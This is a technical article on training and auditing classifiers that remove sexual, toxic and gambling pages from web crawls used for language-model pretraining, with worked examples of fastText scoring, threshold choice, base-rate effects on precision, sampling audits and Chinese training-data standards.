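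A classifier trained on pornographic pages and a random sample of harmless ones can easily learn to call every page about sex pornographic. Mendu and colleagues found that only 0.5% of Common Crawl pages discussed sex without being toxic, so a random sample of 100,000 harmless pages would contain roughly 500 of them. If a developer trains on that sample and 100,000 pornographic pages, a classifier that makes this mistake will mislabel roughly 500 of the 200,000 pages, or 0.25%, and training will do very little to correct it.

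On the raw crawl, such a classifier would look acceptable. Explicit pages made up 2.2% of the crawl, so about 81% of the pages it removed would be explicit. In the already cleaned FineWeb, explicit pages made up 0.9% and harmless pages about sex 1.4%, so only 39% of the pages it removed would be explicit. The classifier does the most harm on a well-cleaned corpus, where harmless pages about sex outnumber explicit ones.

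The problem should be worse for gambling. If the training data contains no news reports, helplines or statutes about betting, the classifier cannot learn to distinguish such pages from advertising.

Markov and colleagues had a small-scale version of this problem with hate speech. Their classifier treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own, because it appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful and 4 safe. The classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", apparently because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

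The remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, called hard negatives. OpenAI's labelling scheme has a class for acceptable, non-erotic sexual content, such as medical and sex-education material. Markov and colleagues also wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, so that the same words appeared in hateful and harmless sentences. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind, the score for hateful content rose from 0.42 to 0.55.

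A developer could do the same for gambling by pairing "Claim your 200% bonus at this casino" with "The regulator fined this casino over its 200% bonus". Real pages are probably better where they exist, because templates are repetitive. When Markov and colleagues added a much larger amount of unchecked synthetic text, their classifier got worse.

In one study, researchers checked what their classifier had learned by deleting words from a training example for as long as its score stayed above 0.8. On average this cut an example from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. If a gambling classifier still gives a helpline page a high score when only the word "casino" is left, it has learned to recognise the topic of gambling.

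### Choosing pages for people to read

Human labels are the best check on labels from other sources, but labelling random samples wastes most of the annotators' effort. In Markov and colleagues' data, only 1.49% of random samples were sexual, so an annotator who read 2,000 samples would find about 30 sexual ones.

Active learning uses the classifier to choose what people label next. In its simplest form, people label the pages with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain, because those labels will improve it the most. Markov and colleagues also selected some samples with high scores, to find more harmful text, and some at random, to keep the training data close to what people actually typed.

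To test active learning, researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 new samples, chose about 2,000 for people to label, and added those to the training data. Sexual content made up 25.5% of the chosen samples, 17 times its share of a random sample. For hateful threats, the rarest category, active learning found 22 times as many examples as random sampling. The classifiers trained this way also performed better in every category than those trained on random samples.

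That was in 2022, and a developer today might start with labels from a language model instead of public datasets. They would still face the problem that active learning addresses, which probably applies to gambling pages in a general crawl.

Active learning can miss a new style of casino page if the first classifier confidently scores it at 0.01. Neither the uncertain selection nor the high-scoring one will include the page, so it will be labelled only if the random selection happens to include it. Pages chosen by active learning are also unsuitable for estimating how much gambling a crawl contains, because the selection favours likely and doubtful cases.

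Human annotators also make mistakes, and the usual audit of random samples misses them when harmful text is rare. An annotator who marks everything as safe will agree with the auditor on almost every sample. For each category, Markov and colleagues instead audited 10 samples that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier had rated as probably harmful.

They also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to score the half it hadn't seen. They flagged every sample whose label the classifier disagreed with. If more than 30% of the flagged samples they checked were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged samples. This works well for careless errors, but it will not find a mistake that all the annotators make, because both classifiers will have learned it.

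### A guide for gambling

A written guide with examples of difficult pages is the best protection against shared mistakes. Markov and colleagues found that annotators fell back on their own opinions when instructions were vague, and they met their annotators regularly to discuss borderline cases and revise the rules. A guide for labelling gambling pages might begin with these six invented examples.

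| Page | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed casino's sign-up page, offering free spins | Gambling | It sells betting. The licence makes no difference |
| "The ten best betting apps", with links that pay the author for each new player | Gambling | It promotes betting, although it looks like a review |
| A newspaper report on a match-fixing trial, with one line of bookmaker's advertising | Harmless | The article reports on betting, and the advertisement is incidental |
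| A helpline's advice on blocking casino websites | Harmless | It discourages gambling |
| A forum post by someone who lost a month's rent at an online casino | Harmless | It names a casino but does not recommend it |
| A table of football odds with no other text | Unclear | It could come from a bookmaker or a newspaper |

The first two rows would be positive training examples and the next three hard negatives. The sixth is best left out of training, since any label would be a guess. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* (2023) handled doubtful cases this way. Its annotators read 504 forum posts, labelled 138 as showing signs of problem gambling and 348 as ordinary talk about gambling, and set aside 11 as inconclusive. The study aimed to identify people in difficulty, not advertising, but both the problem-gambling posts and the ordinary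 ones would make good hard negatives for a filter.

Annotators need a separate rule for newspaper reports, because crawled text often mixes an article with advertising. When Jin and colleagues built a separate classifier for advertisements, their annotators distinguished pages that were entirely advertising from pages that were partly advertising, but the team used both as positive examples. That suits a developer who wants to remove as much advertising as possible, but a gambling filter trained this way would delete sports journalism that appeared alongside a bookmaker's advertisement. Giving partly promotional pages their own label takes annotators little extra effort and lets the developer decide later how to treat them.

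Annotators should also judge the text that the crawler saved, even if the website has since changed. Wang and colleagues labelled new domains by their content on the day of capture, except for pages that redirect visitors elsewhere, which they labelled by the destination. Labelling by destination makes sense for blocking websites, but not for filtering a corpus. If the saved text reads only "Please wait while we transfer you", a gambling label would teach the classifier to treat similar waiting messages as gambling content.

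## How does a classifier score billions of pages?

A developer trains a classifier once but runs it on every page of the crawl. An extra hundredth of a second per page adds about 2,800 hours of computing for a billion pages, so speed largely determines which classifiers are practical. The fastest classifiers use only which words a page contains. Slower ones also use the context of those words, which helps to tell a casino advertisement from an article about gambling addiction.

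### fastText, step by step

The standard cheap classifier is fastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. It runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and doesn't need the graphics chips (GPUs) that larger models use. It scores a page in five steps:

1. Split the page into words, and also list the sequences of neighbouring words. "Claim your bonus" gives three words and two pairs, "claim your" and "your bonus".
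2. Find each item's row in a large table. Every known word has its own row. There are too many possible pairs for that, so a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a number, assigns each pair to one of 10 million rows. Joulin and colleagues used 100 million rows for longer sequences.
3. Look up the vector in each row, which is a list of numbers learned in training.
4. Average all the vectors to get a single vector for the page.
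5. Multiply the average by a weight matrix to get one number for each class, and convert these numbers into probabilities with a function called softmax.

Unrelated pairs sometimes land in the same row and share a vector, as "free spins" and "garden fence" might. This usually does little harm, because most pairs are rare and the average covers many items.

As a formula, the probabilities are

p = softmax(BAx)

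where x lists each item's share of the page, A is the table of vectors (so Ax is the average) and B is the weight matrix. For two classes with outputs s₁ and s₂, softmax gives the first class a probability of e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

Training adjusts A and B to make the following loss as small as possible over N labelled pages:

loss = −(1/N) Σ yₙ log(softmax(BAxₙ))

Here yₙ is 1 for the correct class of page n and 0 for the other, so each page adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. That is 0.01 if the probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

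On a large set of Amazon reviews, fastText took 10 seconds on a CPU to make one pass through the training data, while a 29-layer neural network took 7 hours on a GPU. fastText classified 94.6% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 95.7% for the best neural network.

### A casino advertisement and an article on addiction

Invented vectors of two numbers can illustrate the calculation. The first number is high for words typical of gambling promotion, and the second is high for words typical of other text. Real vectors are longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

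| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| casino, bonus | (4, 0) |
| claim, play | (2, 0) |
| addiction | (0, 4) |
| ruined, families | (0, 2) |
| all other words | (0, 0) |

Suppose the weight matrix makes the gambling output the average vector's first number minus its second, and the harmless output the second minus the first. In the advertisement "Claim your casino bonus", the four word vectors' first numbers add up to 10 and their second numbers add up to 0, so the average vector is (2.5, 0). The outputs are 2.5 for gambling and −2.5 for harmless, which softmax turns into a 99% probability of gambling.

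| Text | Average vector | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Claim your casino bonus | (2.5, 0) | 0.99 |
| Casino addiction ruined families | (1, 2) | 0.12 |
| Casino bonus ruined families | (2, 1) | 0.88 |
| Don't wait, play the casino | (1.2, 0) | 0.92 |
| Wait, don't play the casino | (1.2, 0) | 0.92 |

The classifier gets the second text right because "addiction", "ruined" and "families" outweigh "casino". The third could come from the same article, but it scores 0.88 because "casino" and "bonus" have the same vectors in a warning as in an advertisement. The last two texts mean opposite things but contain the same words, so their averages and scores must be identical.

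Including word pairs preserves some of the word order. With pairs, each of the last two texts has nine items instead of five. If training gives "don't play" the vector (0, 6) and leaves the other pairs at zero, the warning's score falls to 0.50 and the advertisement's to 0.79. But this pair doesn't help with "don't ever play", where the two words aren't adjacent. In Joulin and colleagues' tests on news and reviews, pairs improved accuracy by 1–4%.

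More training can't fix this problem. Each training step moves the vectors of all words that occur once on a page by the same amount in the same direction. Advertisements move the vector for "casino" one way and addiction articles move it back, so it ends up as a compromise between the two. A long article on addiction will usually contain enough words like "counsellor" and "relapse" to score as harmless, provided the training data included similar articles. A short helpline page is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

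fastText can also learn patterns that have little to do with meaning. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the pages to which a fastText quality filter had given the most extreme scores. Some well-formed pages were among them, apparently because the filter had overfitted to particular symbols.

### Reading words in context

A transformer such as BERT also starts with a vector for each token, but then revises it in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector. "Casino" therefore gets different vectors in "join this casino" and "the regulator fined this casino". A final layer converts the result into class probabilities, much as in fastText.

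Attention in BERT compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Such models usually accept at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 English words. Longformer compares most tokens only with their neighbours, so the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to length. Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer on Longformer, and reading 1,024 tokens instead of 512 raised its F1 score from 0.83 to 0.85.

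Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) suggests that context helps a classifier find the right pages without marking many others. It compared fastText with a 32-billion-parameter language model at finding mathematics pages. The language model found 98.0% of the pages from trusted mathematics sites while marking 0.5% of the whole sample. To find 98.5%, fastText had to mark 47.9% of the sample. Essential AI described its fastText classifier as a simple baseline, so a better-trained one would presumably narrow the gap.

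Merrick, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Luxical*, found no such advantage for context in quality filtering. They filtered the same web text with fastText, a BERT-style model and a fast method of their own, then trained a language model on each result. The three language models performed about equally well. Neither study tested gambling or obscene pages, and context probably matters more for telling casino advertisements from gambling warnings than for judging general quality.

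One way to use a transformer with less compute is to leave it unchanged and train only a small network on its output. The transformer turns each page into one vector, called an embedding, and the small network learns to classify the embeddings. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, used this design to rate educational value in 35 languages, with a small network that held less than 1% of the parameters. They pointed out that several networks, including one for adult content, could share the same embeddings with little extra compute. *Apertus* uses the same design for its toxicity filter.

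A developer who corrects some gambling labels can then retrain the small network in minutes and rescore the stored embeddings, without running the transformer again. Multilingual embedding models also give similar vectors to texts with the same meaning in different languages, so a classifier trained on some languages can work in others. Ali and colleagues found that this worked well for educational value in most of their languages, but noticeably less well in Irish, Maltese and Basque. They didn't test sexual text, where slang and euphemisms may transfer less well than textbook prose.

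The weakness of this design is that the embeddings weren't trained to separate promotion from discussion. If an advertisement and a news report about the same casino have almost the same embedding, the small network has little information to distinguish them.

### What a billion pages cost

Ali and colleagues tested speed on pages averaging 690 tokens, or about 3,000 bytes of English text. The estimates below assume pages of that length where a source gives its speed in bytes or tokens.

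Merrick and colleagues measured fastText at 19.0 mebibytes per second, or about 42 hours for a billion pages. Their own method, which feeds counts of token sequences into a small network, was slightly faster at 23.1. The BERT-style model reached only 1.6 even with a GPU, so a billion pages would take about 500 hours.

*Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer computing time for fastText. Processing 15 trillion tokens took 80 CPUs 1,000 hours, or about 3,700 CPU-hours per billion pages. The gap may come from differences in text preparation, settings and the number of processors in each machine. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) timed a similar word-based classifier at 3,002 news articles per second on one CPU, or 93 hours for a billion articles. Even at the slowest of these speeds, a single 80-CPU server would process a billion pages in about two days.

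*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a classifier on fixed embeddings took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. Ali and colleagues processed about 11,000 pages a minute on an older A100. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that Celadon, a small toxicity classifier, takes 5 minutes per 100,000 samples, compared with 3.4 hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose labels it was trained on. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compute-intensive approach, in which small language models write out 18 labels for each page, including one for content safety.

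| Design | Speed reported by | Estimated time for one billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Merrick and colleagues | 42 hours on one machine |
| fastText | Wang, Fu and colleagues | 3,700 CPU-hours |
| Fixed embeddings and a linear model | *The FineWeb Datasets* | 280 GPU-hours (H100) |
| Fixed multilingual embeddings and small networks | Ali and colleagues | 1,500 GPU-hours (A100) |
| Celadon | *Common Corpus* | 830 hours |
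| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | Essential AI | 3,800 GPU-hours (MI300X) |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters | Idahl and colleagues | 10,300 GPU-hours (H100) |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | *Common Corpus* | 34,000 hours |
| Language model, 32 billion parameters | Essential AI | 198,000 GPU-hours (MI300X) |

These figures are rough because the chips, page lengths and number of labels differ, but they vary so widely that their order is mostly clear. The October 2026 crawl would take a little over twice as long in each case.

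A developer can also run classifiers in sequence. If fastText flags 5% of a billion pages as suspicious and the 4-billion-parameter model checks only those, the second stage takes about 515 GPU-hours instead of 10,300. The larger model can clear harmless pages that fastText flagged, but it can't catch a casino page that fastText missed.

### Copying a large model's labels

*LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection of educational pages, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. The usual compromise is distillation, in which a large model labels a sample of pages and a small model learns from those labels. HarmFormer was built this way.

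FineWeb-Edu was built with this method. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 460,000 pages for educational value. A linear model learned to predict those scores from fixed embeddings of 410,000 of the pages and was tested on the other 50,000. It then scored the full 15-trillion-token corpus.

Essential AI had its 32-billion-parameter model label 104.6 million pages, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a sample of them. The smaller size alone made labelling only 3.6 times faster, because the model still wrote long answers. Shortening the answers from 791 tokens to 51 made labelling another 10 times faster. Leaving out the written instructions, which the small model no longer needed after training, made it another 1.4 times faster, for a total speedup of about 50 times. Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion pages in about a week on 512 GPUs, which would have taken the large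 model more than a year.

The copy lost little accuracy on average. Its agreement with two other language models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71, against 0.74 for the original. But the change varied widely between labels. Agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27 for errors in text extraction and rose from 0.67 to 0.87 for depth of reasoning. A developer who copies a gambling label along with a dozen others should therefore test that label separately.

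Ali and colleagues' small networks matched human ratings slightly better than the language models that had supplied their labels, partly because the networks gave finer-grained scores. HarmFormer, however, picked up a mistake from its GPT-4o labels. Most of the harmless pages it wrongly flagged were reports of hateful or violent incidents, a kind of page that the GPT-4o prompt had also misclassified.

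The large model may also refuse to label obscene text. Idahl and colleagues found that the content filters on commercial models sometimes rejected problematic pages, so people had to label a small number by hand. *ToxiTrace* (2026) reports that an older Llama model could not complete a Chinese toxicity test because of its safety training. If a developer drops the refused pages, the most explicit pornography could be missing from the small model's training data.

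### Long pages

Most transformers can't process a long page all at once. The simplest solution is truncation, or scoring only the beginning. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, used the first 512 tokens of each page and assumed that they represented the rest. This is reasonable for writing quality, which tends to be similar throughout a page, but riskier for obscene content, since an erotic story may run for a thousand words before its first sex scene.

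The alternative is to split the page into chunks, score each one, and combine the scores by taking the maximum or the mean. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on whole web pages, they split each page into 500-character chunks, took the maximum score, and flagged pages that scored above 0.4.

In an invented example, a hacker has inserted a short block of casino links near the end of a 4,000-token newspaper article about a local election. The developer splits the page into eight chunks of 500 tokens and sets the threshold at 0.5. Seven chunks score 0.02 for gambling, and the one with the links scores 0.96.

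| Rule | Page score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First chunk only | 0.02 | Keeps the article and the casino links |
| Maximum | 0.96 | Removes the whole article |
| Mean | 0.14 | Keeps the article and the casino links |

No rule in the table keeps the article and removes the links, which would be the ideal result. The mean does the least damage here, because losing a good article is worse than keeping one block of links. But a filter that uses the mean would also keep a forum page where three of the eight chunks are explicit. If those three score 0.96 for sexual content and the rest score 0.02, the mean is only 0.37.

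Using the maximum chunk score would catch the forum page, but like a word blocklist, it is more likely to wrongly remove long documents. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and these errors are independent, a harmless page with 40 chunks has a 33% chance of removal. A sensible compromise is to remove a page only if several chunks score above the threshold, with the minimum set at either two chunks or a quarter of the page's chunks. Either rule would keep the election article and remove the forum page.

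Chunking also removes context. A paragraph in an article on gambling addiction might list the bonuses that casinos use to attract players, and on its own it could look like an advertisement. Longer chunks reduce this problem but make a short block of links harder to detect. fastText has no length limit, but it averages over the whole page, so a few casino links among thousands of ordinary words barely affect the score.

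Some newer models rarely need to split a page. Idahl and colleagues' models accept up to 64,000 tokens, enough for nearly any web page. Developers must still decide how to label an election article that contains a block of casino links.

### Languages without spaces

Thai and Chinese are written without spaces between words. If fastText split such text at spaces, it would treat whole phrases or sentences as single words. Few of these would occur twice, so fastText would have almost nothing to learn from. A program called a segmenter therefore has to divide the text into words first.

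Segmentation can go wrong because the same characters can often be divided in more than one way. The Thai string ตากลม can be ตา กลม ("round eyes") or ตาก ลม ("exposed to the wind"). Segmenters also differ in speed. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues used the nlpO3 segmenter to find offensive Thai words, but switched to the faster ICU segmenter for rules such as minimum page length.

A segmentation error changes which vectors the classifier looks up. Suppose a Chinese page says 网上赌场优惠 ("online casino offers"). The correct segmentation is 网上 ("online"), 赌场 ("casino") and 优惠 ("offers"). If we give these words the invented vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0), their average is (2, 0), and the page scores 0.98 for gambling with the same weight matrix as before.

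The segmenter might wrongly split 赌场 into 赌 ("gamble") and 场 ("place"). Because 场 is also part of the words for "market" and "airport", it might have a harmless vector such as (0, 2), while 赌 has (1, 0). The average then becomes (0.75, 0.5), and the score drops to 0.62. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter would now keep the page.

One segmentation error hardly matters on a long page full of other gambling words, but errors matter more when the segmenter repeatedly splits the name of a new casino that isn't in its dictionary. Word sequences help because the pair 赌 + 场 has its own vector, which can stand in for the missing word. Messmer and colleagues used sequences of up to four words for Chinese and up to two for their other languages, but didn't explain why.

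The pieces don't have to be real words. Language models use subword tokenizers, which split text into frequent fragments learned from data and don't depend on spaces. Wang, Fu and colleagues used one with fastText and found that it worked better than Jieba, a popular Chinese segmenter, and better than splitting at spaces in English. The classifier only has vectors for the pieces it saw in training, so changing how text is split means training it again.

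## Where is the cut-off set, and how are the errors measured?

The choice of threshold trades false positives for false negatives. Suppose a classifier for sexual text scores one million pages, of which 30,000 (3%) are explicit. These invented results show how it might perform at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Explicit pages removed | Explicit pages kept | Harmless pages removed | Recall | Precision |
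|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28,500 | 1,500 | 38,800 | 95% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 26,400 | 3,600 | 9,700 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 21,000 | 9,000 | 1,940 | 70% | 92% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 catches another 2,100 explicit pages but also removes 29,100 more harmless ones, or about 14 for each extra explicit page caught. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 keeps 7,760 more harmless pages but lets through 5,400 more explicit ones, so only about 1.4 harmless pages are kept for each extra explicit page let through. For a developer willing to lose ten harmless pages to remove one explicit page, 0.5 is therefore the best of the three cut-offs. Someone building a talking toy might accept losing twenty, which would make 0.2 the better choice.

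A test on labelled pages can supply these exchange rates. It can't tell the developer how many harmless pages an explicit one is worth.

### Dolma: 0.4 or 0.0004

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) described in *Dolma* how they chose a threshold for their English corpus of three trillion tokens. They trained two fastText classifiers on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, one for hate and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. The NSFW classifier presumably learned mostly from comments labelled "obscene", and so from swearing.

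They scored sentences instead of pages, and deleted every sentence above the threshold. This suits classifiers trained on short comments. It would also remove the block of casino links near the end of the election article and keep the rest. But as with chunking, the classifier loses context.

They tried two thresholds that were very far apart:

| Threshold | Share of text removed | Performance of a model trained on the rest |
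|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally higher |

The models in this comparison had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The tests covered question answering and common sense, so they did not measure whether either model was safer.

The thresholds are so far apart because of how the scores were distributed. Soldaini and colleagues found one peak near 0 and another near 1. With so few sentences in between, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would probably have changed little. To remove much more text, they had to cut into the peak near 0, where the classifier rates almost everything as harmless. Plotting the scores before choosing a threshold helps, since a round number like 0.5 may fall in a range that contains few scores.

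Surely less than a third of the sentences on the web are hateful or obscene. Mendu and colleagues classed only 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, even under a broader definition. Most of what the low threshold removed must have been harmless, yet the model trained on the remaining text did better. Perhaps sentences with slightly raised scores tend to be chatty or badly written, in which case the toxicity filter was working as a quality filter.

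Soldaini and colleagues chose 0.4 anyway, because the stricter threshold would have left them with less than the two to three trillion tokens they wanted. Their quality, content and deduplication filters removed mostly different text, which they had not expected, so the losses added up. For later versions they planned to start with more of Common Crawl and filter more strictly. Dolma's threshold therefore depended on how much text was available, and a developer with a larger supply has no particular reason to copy it.

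### The worst 5% in every language

Another approach is to choose what share of documents to remove, which then determines the threshold. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, did this for Apertus, a pair of open models trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. In each of nine languages, they removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores.

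Cutting by rank has a real advantage here. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. Scores from such a classifier are too high for the web, where toxic pages are much rarer. If a score *s* is an accurate probability on the balanced examples, then for a page from a crawl

odds of being toxic = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b)

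where *b* is the base rate. If 3% of pages are toxic, a page that scores 0.5 has only a 3% chance of being toxic, and a page has to score 0.97 before it is more likely toxic than not. These figures would differ from language to language. A fixed share avoids the problem, and the developer knows in advance how much text will go.

The disadvantage is that languages differ in how much bad text they contain. The table below is for three invented languages with a million pages each, and a perfect classifier that ranks every toxic page above every harmless one.

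| Toxic pages in the language | Toxic pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Toxic pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 (5%) | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 (10%) | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Four-fifths of the pages removed in the cleanest language are harmless, while half of the toxic pages in the dirtiest language stay. A better classifier can't help, because this one already ranks the pages perfectly. In general, if a share *b* of pages is toxic and a filter removes a share *q*, its precision is at most b/q and its recall is at most q/b. Losing harmless pages, as in the first row, could hurt small languages most.

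One remedy is to have people label a few hundred pages in each language, estimate the base rate from those, and set the share to match. The amount of sexual or gambling spam also rises and falls over time, so a developer might need to repeat the estimate for each crawl.

The Apertus filter also covered less of the corpus than the 5% figure suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not apply it to code, mathematics or two collections of educational web pages, which they considered clean enough already. One of these collections, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of training. The filter's main labels cover four kinds of bias, plus violence and abuse, but not gambling or obscenity. An ordinary casino page should therefore get a low score, and a pornographic page without abuse may well get one too.

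### Precision on a test set and on a crawl

The middle row of the first table assumes a recall of 88%, which is what HarmFormer reached on sexual content, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. With the same two error rates, precision depends entirely on how common explicit pages are:

| Explicit pages per million | Explicit pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
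| 500,000 (a balanced test set) | 440,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 30,000 (3%) | 26,400 | 9,700 | 73% |
| 3,000 (0.3%) | 2,640 | 9,970 | 21% |

The formula behind the last column is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where *r* is recall, *f* is the share of harmless pages that the filter flags and *b* is the base rate. A filter with a precision of 99% on a balanced test set can therefore remove mostly harmless pages on a crawl.

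Developers would do better to publish a filter's recall (*r*) and the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags (*f*), so that others can work out the precision for their own corpora. But measuring *f* takes a lot of harmless pages. To keep HarmFormer's test precision of 92% on a crawl where 2.2% of pages are explicit, a filter with the same recall could flag only about one in 580 of the harmless pages. A test set with 500 harmless pages is too small to show whether a filter stays within that limit.

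Even *f* depends on the corpus as well as the classifier. It rises when a corpus has more pages that are hard to judge, such as the harmless pages about sex that Mendu and colleagues found to be more common in FineWeb than in raw Common Crawl.

Base rates also explain why a second filter achieves less than the first. After the filter in the middle row has run, 3,600 explicit pages remain among 963,900, or 0.37%. A second filter that is just as good and makes unrelated mistakes would remove 3,168 explicit pages and 9,603 harmless ones, a precision of 25%. That may be acceptable for a children's product, but for most other purposes it removes too many harmless pages.

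A developer can't calculate a gambling filter's precision in advance, because there is no good published estimate of how common gambling pages are. The developer has to measure it by reading pages the filter removed.

### How to audit a filtered corpus

Soldaini and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could inspect all of Dolma by hand. Auditors therefore need one sample of the removed pages to find false positives and another of the kept pages to find false negatives.

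Precision is the easier of the two to estimate. If an auditor reads 400 randomly chosen pages that the filter removed and finds that 292 were explicit, precision is about 73%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about four percentage points, which is good enough for most decisions.

Missed pages are much harder to measure because they are so rare. In the example, an auditor who reads 300 of the kept pages should expect to find about one explicit page, and has a one in three chance of finding none. Finding none does not mean that none are there. If a share *p* of the kept pages is bad, the chance that *n* random pages include no bad ones is

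(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction *p* of the kept pages is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* pages contains none of them falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So an auditor who finds no bad pages in a sample of 300 can say with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of the kept pages are bad. That could still leave about 9,600 explicit pages, and the filter's recall could be as low as 73%. If a sample of 3,000 contains no bad pages, the limit drops to 0.1%.

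The sample must also represent the pages that the classifier will filter. Before building their test set, Mendu and colleagues checked that their first GPT-4o search caught all the relevant pages in a collection of about 200. By the same rule, the search could miss up to 1.5% of such pages. But they had found the collection by typing their topics into search engines, so this limit applies only to pages that a search engine readily connects with the topic, which excludes a disguised casino page on a hacked school website.

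Auditors can get more from the same amount of reading with stratified sampling. They divide the kept pages into bands by score, sample each band separately, and read proportionally more from the bands where they expect to find mistakes. In the example, an auditor with time to read 3,000 pages might get these results:

| Score | Kept pages | Pages read | Explicit pages found | Estimated explicit pages in the band |
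|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 900 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 50,000 | 600 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 13,900 | 400 | 49 | 1,700 |
| Total | 963,900 | 3,000 | 63 | 3,600 |

The auditor has to scale up each band separately before adding the results. Dividing 63 by 3,000 would give 2.1%, more than five times the true rate, because the sample deliberately over-represents doubtful pages.

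A simple random sample would need about 6,400 pages to estimate the total as precisely as the stratified sample does. Its first 3,000 pages would include only about 11 explicit ones, whereas the stratified sample contains 63, enough to show what kinds of page the filter tends to miss.

The lowest band is worth sampling even though 2,000 pages yielded only two finds, because it contains a quarter of the missed pages, and these are the classifier's most confident errors. It also contributes most of the uncertainty in the estimate for the whole corpus, which would drop from 3,600 missed pages to 3,150 with one find instead of two.

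Auditors' mistakes distort the estimate more when a category is rare. If a reader wrongly marks one harmless page in 200 as explicit, the apparent share of explicit pages among those the filter kept rises from 0.37% to about 0.87%. A second person should read every page that the first marks as explicit, which takes little extra work because there are only a few dozen.

### China's acceptance test

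Chinese regulators have made this kind of sampling an official test. A committee of the Standardization Administration of China set out the test in the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024, and developers were to submit the results when they registered an AI service with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the main limits and adds a smaller check.

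Developers must filter all their training data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The 2025 standard also requires separate tools for each language. The numerical tests cover "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means 29 listed risks. Two more risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to certain specialised services.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Condition for passing | Bad items that could remain in a billion |
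|---|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% bad | 50 million |
| Filtered data (2025 standard only) | 1,000 items | None bad, or any bad ones recorded and left out of training | 3 million, if the sample is clean |
| All training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks | 40 million |
| All training data, by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks | 20 million, plus any the tools miss |

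The 5% limit on sources was a late addition to the standard on training data. A 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, had no such limit in its rules for collecting and preparing data. Soldaini and colleagues applied a similar rule to the Reddit posts in Dolma, dropping any forum where more than 10% of posts were tagged NSFW.

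How strict the 5% limit is depends on what counts as a source. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China define a source, in the companion standard GB/T 45654-2025, as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like". If each domain is a source, every pornography site fails, but a newspaper passes if 4% of its pages carry bookmakers' articles. If Common Crawl as a whole is a source, it might pass without filtering, since Mendu and colleagues found that 4.1% of its pages were toxic. The comparison is rough because their categories differ from the Chinese list, which includes political offences and copyright infringement.

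The hand check of 4,000 items tests reasonably well whether a corpus exceeds the 4% limit. A corpus passes if at most 160 of the sampled items are bad. It has about a 96% chance of passing if 3.5% of the corpus is bad, and about a 7% chance if 4.5% is bad. However, the limit is generous. It applies to all the risks combined, so a corpus with no other problems could pass with 4% pornography, nearly twice the share of sexual content that Mendu and colleagues found in unfiltered Common Crawl.

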